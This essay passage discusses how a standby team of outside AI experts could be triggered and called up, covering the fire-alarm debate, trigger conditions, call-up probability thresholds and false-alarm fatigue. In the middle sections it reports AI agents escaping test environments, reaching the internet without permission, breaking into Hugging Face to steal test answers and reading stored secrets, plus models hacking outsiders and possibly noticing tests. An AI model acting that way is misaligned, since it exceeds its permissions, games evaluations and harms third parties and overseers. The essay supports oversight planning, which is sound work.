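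None of this forces a company to give outside experts access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September, calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. A standing contract could go a little further by requiring the company to answer a request for emergency access within 24 hours and to give reasons if it refuses. The roster's coordinator could then publish the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a milder version of this right, which allows Apollo's team to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

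## How would anyone know that the critical period has come?

With a standing contract, an outside expert could start work within two or three days of a call, but someone first has to decide to call her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in 2017 that there will be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. He meant that no event before such a system exists will convince everyone that it is time to act and assure them that everyone else agrees.

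### The fire alarm debate

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke drifted into the room. Students who sat alone reacted 75% of the time, but only three of the eight groups of three students did (38%). If each group member had acted as if alone, at least one would have reacted 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³), so the presence of others evidently held people back. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, the real student reacted only 10% of the time.

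Yudkowsky explains that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while glancing at the others, who also look calm. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment. He expected the signs of advanced AI to be like the smoke, because experts could always dispute them. People would keep feeling uncertain, and would mistake their fear of looking foolish for doubt about the danger.

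Katja Grace (2021), who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks, replied in the essay *Beyond fire alarms*. She agreed that social pressure makes people slower to act but doubted that real fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed seated even though an alarm was also ringing. Real alarms often work because they wake people up, or because a school or employer has ordered everyone to leave. She thought groups mostly escape danger by gradual escalation. One person asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another goes to look, and each expression of concern makes the next one easier. The world responded to the ozone hole in roughly this way. A reader objected that there is remarkably little evidence of people coordinating well before a danger arrives unless something creates common knowledge of it, and gave Covid-19 as a counterexample.

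Events in autumn 2026 partly support Grace. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz describes a "preference cascade" among AI company staff, with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as the tipping point. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned and admitted that such warnings had become "something of a cliché". But as Yudkowsky expected, people still disagree about how close the danger is.

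The dispute matters less for a reserve than for the public. Yudkowsky was looking for a signal that would get everyone to act, while a reserve manager only needs a few dozen people and their employers to act, and they can agree on a signal beforehand. Grace's most useful point for reserve managers is that people build fire alarms. People decide how much smoke should set one off and tell the occupants what to do when it rings.

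### Who sees each signal first

| Signal | Who sees it first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | The company that trained the model | Models outgrow the tests and may notice them |
| AI's share of AI research | The company's own staff | Outsiders depend on the company's data |
| Incidents | The victim, or the company's security team | The cause is unclear at first and open to argument later |
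| Companies' declared thresholds | The company's leaders | They interpret the thresholds and can change them |
| Expert forecasts | Anyone who follows them | Most forecasters know only the public models |

Capability scores are the easiest signal to follow, but they stop being informative once every model does well. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. Public scores also leave out models that companies use only internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added internal models to the data.

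Outsiders learned about AI's effect on research speed especially late. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR found in its November report that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. The public therefore got this estimate about a year after the faster period began. METR also cautioned that the speedup might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade.

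Incidents are harder to deny, but companies can dispute what they mean. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that cases of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

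A company's own thresholds could serve as triggers, but the company may change them or be slow to say it has crossed them. Anthropic can change its safety policy at any time, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, advises treating it as a plan, not a set of commitments. After reading METR's November report, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but the company had not yet declared this itself. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised only that it would report in the coming weeks on where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

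### Three events of 2026

Suppose a reserve manager had a dozen expert reviewers on call throughout 2026, along with a longer list of security specialists and ordinary researchers. She would have had to consider using them after three events that year.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, as Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among Anthropic's partners. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling.

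Nearly all this evidence came from Anthropic, and few outsiders could test the model. The manager would have been right to phone some security specialists and ask whether software maintainers needed help fixing the flaws. She had little reason to call up everyone, since Anthropic was holding the model back and large firms were already working on fixes.

Later events support a limited response. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with added safeguards. Reservists called up in April to deal with a public release would have waited two months for one.

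The breach of Hugging Face in July was a stronger case for a call-up, and OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the public learned of it. The table combines dates from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
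| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 26 August |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | 26 August |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | The same day |
| 21 July | OpenAI said that its models were responsible | The same day |

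In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had found an unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability. On 20 July it had described a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But many details were missing. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions that week. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that by 29 July Hugging Face had published 23 pages and OpenAI seven bullet points.

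A reasonable manager would have called up several reviewers on 21 July and offered them to both companies. Hugging Face had already contained the attack, so a large emergency team was unnecessary, but someone independent had to establish what the models had done. The three outsiders who eventually investigated had more records than they could read.

OpenAI's technical report in August showed that the incident was worse than it first appeared. The agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. Inside OpenAI, they had read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems. By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Calling up reviewers on 21 July would therefore have been justified, but it would have come about eight weeks after the first known sign. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could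 have triggered an earlier response".

There was no new incident in October, but METR said on the 20th that it was not confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. METR was reviewing the section of Anthropic's August risk report that rated this risk as low. It agreed with that rating for the models of July, mainly because they were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. The risk report itself had disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, which is listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

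The manager would have been right not to call anyone up that week, because METR thought the risk was low and there was no urgent task to give people. But she had good reason to check on Anthropic more often and to finish any missing contracts, much as a landlord would after hearing that the smoke detectors might be faulty.

Sixteen days later, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The finding does not show that the October conclusion was wrong, but METR had been reassured mainly by the models' limited abilities, and those abilities were growing faster than most outsiders knew. METR had been collecting the data since mid-August, and Mowshowitz was surprised that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

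### Forecasts that came true early

If even evaluators with inside access can be surprised, a manager can't rely on forecasts to tell her when to be ready. In October the writer Benjamin Todd compared about 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

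| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
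| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Company leaders made the most accurate forecasts, though what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. This is a problem for a reserve manager, because company leaders also have the most to gain from exciting forecasts.

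Forecasts don't always run late, despite Todd's results. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The large miss was on a hacking test, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low, and hacking caused alarm in both April and July 2026. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, including several of his own, and none of them was about when a critical period would begin.

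Even so, his findings are a reason not to tie a reserve's preparations to a forecast date. If a manager had wanted her reviewers vetted by the time AI could handle three-hour tasks, and had trusted the usual forecast, she would have aimed for December 2026 and been eight months late. Warnings can come after the best time to act, though false alarms are the more familiar worry.

### What a usable trigger looks like

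Grace recommended choosing measurable conditions before social pressure sets in, getting respected authorities to agree on what they mean, and publishing how close the world is to meeting them. "AI becomes dangerously capable" would fail as a trigger, because people could argue about it indefinitely. The conditions below are specific enough for an outsider to check, and each has a date on which it would have been met in 2026:

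| Condition | First met |
|---|---|
| A leading company withholds its best model from general release because of the harm it could do | 7 April |
| A company confirms that its AI agents broke into another organization's systems without permission | 21 July |
| A reviewer with inside access doubts that a company's methods would detect a higher risk | 20 October |
| A reviewer with inside access estimates that a company's progress has sped up by at least half | 5 November |

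These conditions are easy to write with hindsight, and a list drawn up in January would probably have missed some of them, so the manager also needs the power to act when something unforeseen happens. Meeting a condition should force a decision within a set time, perhaps 48 hours, but the number of people to call should not be fixed in advance.

Each condition also needs an expiry date. A FrontierMath score of 50% would have been notable in January 2026 but unremarkable by September. Anthropic plans to publish risk reports every three to six months, so outsiders may be working from old information. The manager should also have to investigate if no independent reviewer has reported on a leading company's internal models for three months.

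The organizers can make a trigger hard to argue away by naming in advance who decides whether a condition has been met. If it has been met, anyone who decides against acting should have to send the reservists their reasons in writing. Companies can also settle such questions in advance. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether the activity they saw was serious enough to stop an evaluation. They would not have had to make that judgment if a rule had required stopping any test in which agents leave their assigned environment.

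One named person should decide, with a deputy for when she is away. In another experiment that Grace describes, people who had ignored a fire alarm left promptly once someone in a safety vest told them to go. The decision-maker should not work for the company involved, and her job should not be at risk if she follows the rule and the alarm proves false. She can ask others for advice, such as Sentinel's forecasters, but should collect each adviser's view in writing before they talk to one another. Otherwise they may take their cue from each other, as people did in the smoke-filled room.

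The manager also needs information from inside the companies, since their staff see most signals first. An assessor embedded in a company could have a contract that lets him tell her that a condition has been met without revealing the evidence. METR's November report is a partial precedent, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence but let METR publish its conclusion. If an assessor with such a contract had been inside OpenAI on 27 June and seen the alert, the manager could have known 24 days before the public did.

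## When should a reserve be called up, if some alarms are false?

A trigger can force a reserve manager to decide within 48 hours, when she may not yet know whether the alarm is real. She has to weigh the harm of a needless call-up against the harm of leaving people at home when they could have helped. If she can compare the two even roughly, she can work out how sure she needs to be before calling up the reserve.

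### The call-up rule

Let C be the loss from a needless call-up, L the net loss from leaving the reserve at home when the alarm is real, and p the probability that it is real. The average loss is (1 − p) × C from calling the reserve up and p × L from leaving it at home. These are equal when p is C ÷ (C + L), so the manager should call up the reserve whenever p is higher than that.

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace it to work by Pauker and Kassirer almost 50 years earlier. When nobody can put figures on the harms, they suggest starting with the probability of illness and working out how much worse one mistake must be than the other to justify treatment. If a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, treatment makes sense only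 if failing to treat a sick patient would be at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. A reserve manager can likewise ask how much worse missing a real emergency would have to be than responding to a false alarm to justify a call-up.

Weather forecasters usually write the bar as C ÷ L, because their L is the loss before subtracting the cost of acting. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this formula to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose $60 worth of work, and a wolf would kill about $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms might then be false.

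For an AI reserve, suppose there is a 5% chance that the critical period begins in any given quarter. The alarm sounds in 80% of the quarters when it does begin and in 10% of the others. In 1,000 such quarters, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Critical period begins | 40 | 10 |
| It does not begin | 95 | 855 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 are real, so any one alarm has about a 30% chance of being real. If L is four times C, the bar is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, so the manager should call up the reserve, even though about seven in ten of these call-ups would turn out to be needless.

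The answer depends heavily on the 5% base rate, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. If the base rate were 2%, the same alarm would be real only 14% of the time, and she should wait. If it were 10%, the alarm would be real 47% of the time. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise the original 30% to 77%, but it would add much less if both alarms relied on the same company's data.

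C has to include the harm a false alarm does to the reserve itself, because after a few needless call-ups the manager might have nobody left to call. That harm can far exceed the wages, so a loss only four times C may be realistic even in a critical period. At $800 per person per day, calling up a dozen reviewers for four five-day weeks costs about $192,000 in wages. If C covered only those wages and the reviewers could prevent $100 million of damage, the manager should call them up whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds about 0.2%, which would mean responding to practically every alarm.

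### A reserve that works only twice

Suppose the reservists will leave their jobs for her at most twice. A false alarm then also uses up one of her two call-ups. If there is a 25% chance that she will later need the one she wasted, and she would lose 4C without it, the false alarm adds an expected loss of 0.25 × 4C, or C. A needless call-up now loses her 2C instead of C, so L is only twice as large as that loss. The probability needed to justify a call-up rises to 33%, and at 30% she should wait.

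After one false alarm, the manager has one call-up left. If there is a 75% chance she will need it later, the total loss from wasting it is 4C, the same as from missing a real alarm. This raises the bar for using it to a 50% chance that the alarm is real. A manager who follows the rule therefore becomes more cautious as she uses up the reserve.

### When waiting makes the reserve useless

Saving a call-up is pointless if it will be worth little later. The reservists' knowledge may go out of date, their funder may lose patience, or AI may take over the work they were meant to do. If any of these cuts the chance of a useful later call-up from 25% to 5%, a false alarm costs only 1.2C. The threshold for calling people up then falls to 23%, so she should do it at 30% after all.

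She may also be able to wait for better information. Suppose an assessor inside the company will determine within a week whether the alarm is real. If the manager calls people up now, her expected loss is 0.7 × C, because there is a 70% chance the alarm is false. If she waits, she loses some share of the reserve's benefit in the 30% of cases where the alarm is real. With L at 4C, waiting is better unless the week's delay would destroy more than about 58% of that benefit. It easily could in a cyberattack, where the first decisions come within days. If the alarm concerns a year-long automation of AI research, a week probably matters much less, and she should wait.

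The forum post *When should the fire alarm go off* uses a simple model to examine what happens when people set the threshold for an alarm using the wrong odds of disaster. Underestimating the odds by a factor of 20 could lead to far greater losses than overestimating them by the same factor, especially if the disaster was unlikely but very bad. This is an argument for erring toward action, but the model leaves out any effect of a false alarm on how people respond to the next alarm.

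### Do false alarms wear people out?

Most of the evidence comes from warnings about storms and floods. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, close to the share in the worked example. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with more and fewer false alarms. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, other things being equal. But we can't tell from casualty figures whether people ignored the warnings.

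In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning about how they had responded. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But residents' impressions of how often false alarms happened were only weakly related to the actual rate. Nearly two-thirds put the frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most areas more than half the warnings were false. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who haven't noticed them, and the team urged significant caution.

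Lim, Liu and Egnoto's later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys with about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. The actual ratio of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. Respondents reported their own behavior, and some may have remembered being more careful than they were.

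Japanese research is also divided. *Does flood early warning performance affect flood damage?* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2026) covers 127 municipalities hit by the 2018 floods. Places with a higher share of false alarms beforehand had more deaths, injuries and property losses, while missed warnings had no clear effect. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 997 people on the island of Kyushu. People who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, but, as in the American surveys, their perceptions were unrelated to the actual share of false alarms.

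Experiments haven't settled the matter either. PreventionWeb, a site on disaster risk, describes a University of Washington experiment as the first evidence that false alarms make people ignore weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment as finding that lowering the proportion of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance with warnings.

Repeated false alarms probably do some harm, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. The harm could be greater for a reserve, because a call-up takes weeks, while sheltering from a tornado takes minutes. FEMA's staff refused call-ups more often as one real hurricane followed another in 2017, so fatigue may be a bigger problem for a reserve than disbelief.

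A manager could respond by raising the probability threshold for a call-up. Roulston and Smith modelled forecasters whose audience complies less often when warnings are less reliable. In one version, where the burden of acting is very small compared with the possible loss, the best threshold was 58% instead of nearly zero. But when confident warnings were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced total losses by less than 5%. An AI reserve is probably closer to this second case, so its manager would gain more from making false alarms easier to bear than from raising the threshold.

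A stricter standard for issuing warnings can lead forecasters to miss more tornadoes, as has happened in the US. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the share of false warnings fell from 73% to 70% between 2011 and 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%.

### Two flu alarms

In early 1976 a new swine flu virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, before officials suspended it on 16 December. The virus had not spread beyond the base. The vaccine had caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form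 of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job early the next year.

The new health secretary asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to review the affair. They criticized officials for deciding more than necessary at the outset and for not preparing to reconsider. The government could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited to see whether the virus returned before injecting anyone.

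Long-term figures don't clearly support the common claim that the 1976 flu vaccination campaign caused lasting distrust of flu vaccines. The share of Americans over 65 who had a yearly flu vaccination rose from about a third in 1989 to about two-thirds in 1999. The campaign may still have reduced uptake in the first years afterwards.

In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a flu pandemic. The pandemic was real but milder than planners had feared. British officials had prepared for up to 65,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case, and 457 people died. Worldwide, laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, though researchers later estimated the true number at around 280,000. Critics accused the organization of exaggerating the threat to benefit drug companies. In 2011 a review committee chaired by Fineberg found no evidence of this.

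France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for the 2009 flu pandemic but vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. The next winter, vaccination against ordinary flu among French people at higher risk fell from about 60% to 52%, and it kept falling for several years. In the United States, seasonal flu vaccination rose slightly after the pandemic, from about 41% to 43%. The difference may be partly because France used special vaccination centres and at first left out family doctors, whom many patients trusted more.

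The 2009 case also shows that people can disagree about whether an alarm was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and slightly more described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. A reserve manager would want her reservists to see a needless call-up the second way, and they are more likely to if she explains her reasons at the start.

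### Working flat out for a date that passes

Someone who expects advanced AI in a particular year can call herself up by working flat out until then. In 2025 a writer on an AI safety forum proposed that people agree to consider relaxing in 2028 if the world still looked much the same, and to ask then whether distress, rather than evidence, had been driving their sense of urgency. The writer feared that deadlines that keep passing would exhaust people and make later warnings less credible. One example of a deadline was the date in AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI far surpasses people within a few years.

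One reader replied that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines expected such AI between 2032 and 2037. About 80% of the predictions on record would therefore still be unresolved in 2028. The writer conceded that it was much harder than expected to find a date on which everyone would reconsider. Another reader pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence that advanced AI was further away, but hardly any evidence that it would be safe.

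Others disagreed about when to work hardest. One reader thought that working flat out in 2025 and relaxing in 2028 was backwards. They wanted most people to work less hard at first and harder as the danger approached, with a few always at full speed in case the danger came early. Another said their effort would barely change if the date moved five years closer or 15 years further away, because they were already doing the work they wanted to do.

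Nobody has measured what happens to people when the date they expected passes. Anna Salamon's depression after years of working as though little time was left is a warning, but one case can't show how common the problem is. 2028 also hasn't arrived yet. AI progress in 2026 was faster than most forecasts predicted, so anyone who relaxed in 2025 because they expected a long wait may have been as badly mistaken as those who worked too hard.

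Part of the problem is that people misinterpret small probabilities. One reader guessed that *AI 2027* meant there was something like a 10% chance of its scenario happening by that year, which seemed worth preparing for. A co-author replied that he had actually expected it that soon, and that his estimate had since moved back by about a year. The reader thought most people treat 10% as either impossible or certain. Similarly, in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy warns of a small chance of a wolf, and the villagers call him an alarmist when none appears.

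Under the call-up rule, if the chance that the critical period comes in a given year is 10%, working flat out that year is worthwhile only if holding back during the critical period would be at least nine times as bad as a wasted effort. Someone who works flat out for four years running, each with a 10% chance, has about a 66% chance of being wrong every time. A person with a normal job in the field should therefore wait for an observable trigger instead of choosing a year in advance.

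### Ways to soften the choice

So far the manager has had only two options, calling everyone or calling nobody. She can lower the cost of being wrong in several ways:

| Measure | What it reduces | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Partial call-up | The number of people a false alarm disrupts | Too few people at first if the alarm is real |
| Stages | Delay, because people prepare before they have to leave | The manager may stay at a middle stage to avoid a decision |
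| Rotation | How often any one person has to come | Each group needs every specialty |
| Automatic stand-down date | The length of a needless call-up | A justified call-up may end too soon |
| Rest afterwards | Exhaustion and later refusals | Fewer people are free if another alarm follows |
| Small incidents as exercises | Waste, because people gain practice | Frequent small calls can also tire people |

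A partial call-up usually helps most. Calling up 12 reviewers for four weeks uses 240 working days, and the benefit if the alarm is real might be worth 960. Suppose the manager first sends three people for one week, which uses 15 days, and they achieve a quarter of the full benefit because early work matters most. Sending them is then worthwhile if the alarm has at least a 6% chance of being real, while calling up everyone else requires about a 24% chance. If the chance is 14%, she should send only the three, who would also help her judge whether to call the rest.

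The same idea applies to preparation, which can be done in stages. Watanabe and colleagues describe Japan's disaster warnings, which have five levels. At the first, residents check the weather forecast, and at the second they confirm their evacuation route. At the third they prepare or leave voluntarily, and at the fourth they must leave. The fifth means that lives are already in danger. A reserve's manager could likewise ask people first to confirm that they are free, then to warn their employers and test their accounts, and only then to travel. The early stages take each person an hour or two, so the manager can use them often.

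Giving people the probability makes such graded responses easier. Ugarov estimated in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* that replacing yes-or-no tornado warnings with probabilities would save the United States $76–139 million a year, counting casualties and time spent sheltering. More people would watch the threat closely, and those who would lose more by sheltering would wait until the danger was high. Reservists could do the same. Someone between jobs might report for duty when the probability reached 15%, while a professor in the middle of a term might wait for 40%.

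Rotation works best when people can replace one another. Twelve reviewers, two in each of six specialties, could split into two groups of six that take turns being called up first. But neither group would have a substitute for an absent specialist. The manager could instead rotate only the ordinary researchers and keep both specialists in each field on call.

A call-up can drag on because nobody wants to end it too early. A stand-down date prevents this. The call-up might end after 14 days unless the manager extends it and gives her reasons in writing. If needless call-ups would otherwise last six weeks, this cuts their cost to about a third and lowers the probability of a real alarm needed to justify a call-up from 20% to about 8%. It also requires a second decision, which the 1976 vaccination campaign lacked. An extension should be easy to get when the evidence has become stronger.

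People need as much rest after a false alarm as after a real one, since they worked just as hard. The manager should include several paid days off in the cost of every call-up. She should also keep some people at home, so that they are fresh if a second alarm comes while the others are resting.

Treating small incidents as exercises changes how people see the time they spent on them. Watanabe and colleagues found that false alarms discouraged evacuation less among people who felt positive about them. They suggest that the Japanese authorities call a false alarm a practice swing instead of a swing and a miss. In a reserve, false alarms could actually serve as practice. If three reviewers spend a week on a minor incident at an AI company, they learn the company's systems, and the manager can cancel a planned exercise of the same length. The reserve then spends little extra on the false alarm.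 Reservists should know beforehand that some calls will serve as practice, or the new name will look like an excuse.

The manager should also explain every false alarm afterwards. According to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. Unexplained alarms can do lasting harm. *Nautilus* reports that the dam warning system in Carnation, Washington, gave eight false alarms in four years, which left residents with lingering stress and anxiety. A reserve should tell new members how many false alarms to expect. If 70% of alarms are false, the chance that the first three are all false is about one in three.

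### Who pays for each mistake

A needless call-up mainly harms a few people. Reservists lose time with their families and may miss a deadline or a promotion. Their employers have to manage without them, and the funder pays for work nobody needed. Other safety organizations may lose credibility too, because outsiders don't always distinguish one group's warning from another's.

A missed alarm could harm millions of people, few of whom would know that anyone had considered calling up the reserve and decided against it. But the manager may lose her job over a visible false alarm, as the head of the Centers for Disease Control did, so she has a personal reason to set the threshold for a call-up too high. She may instead set it too low if her organization gains money and attention from each call-up while employers bear most of the cost.

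The reserve can correct for both by paying reservists and their employers the full cost of every call-up, including needless ones. The manager then has to count that cost when she decides, and people who came for nothing have less reason to refuse next time. Her performance review should consider whether the probabilities she estimated were reasonable over several alarms, including those she ignored.
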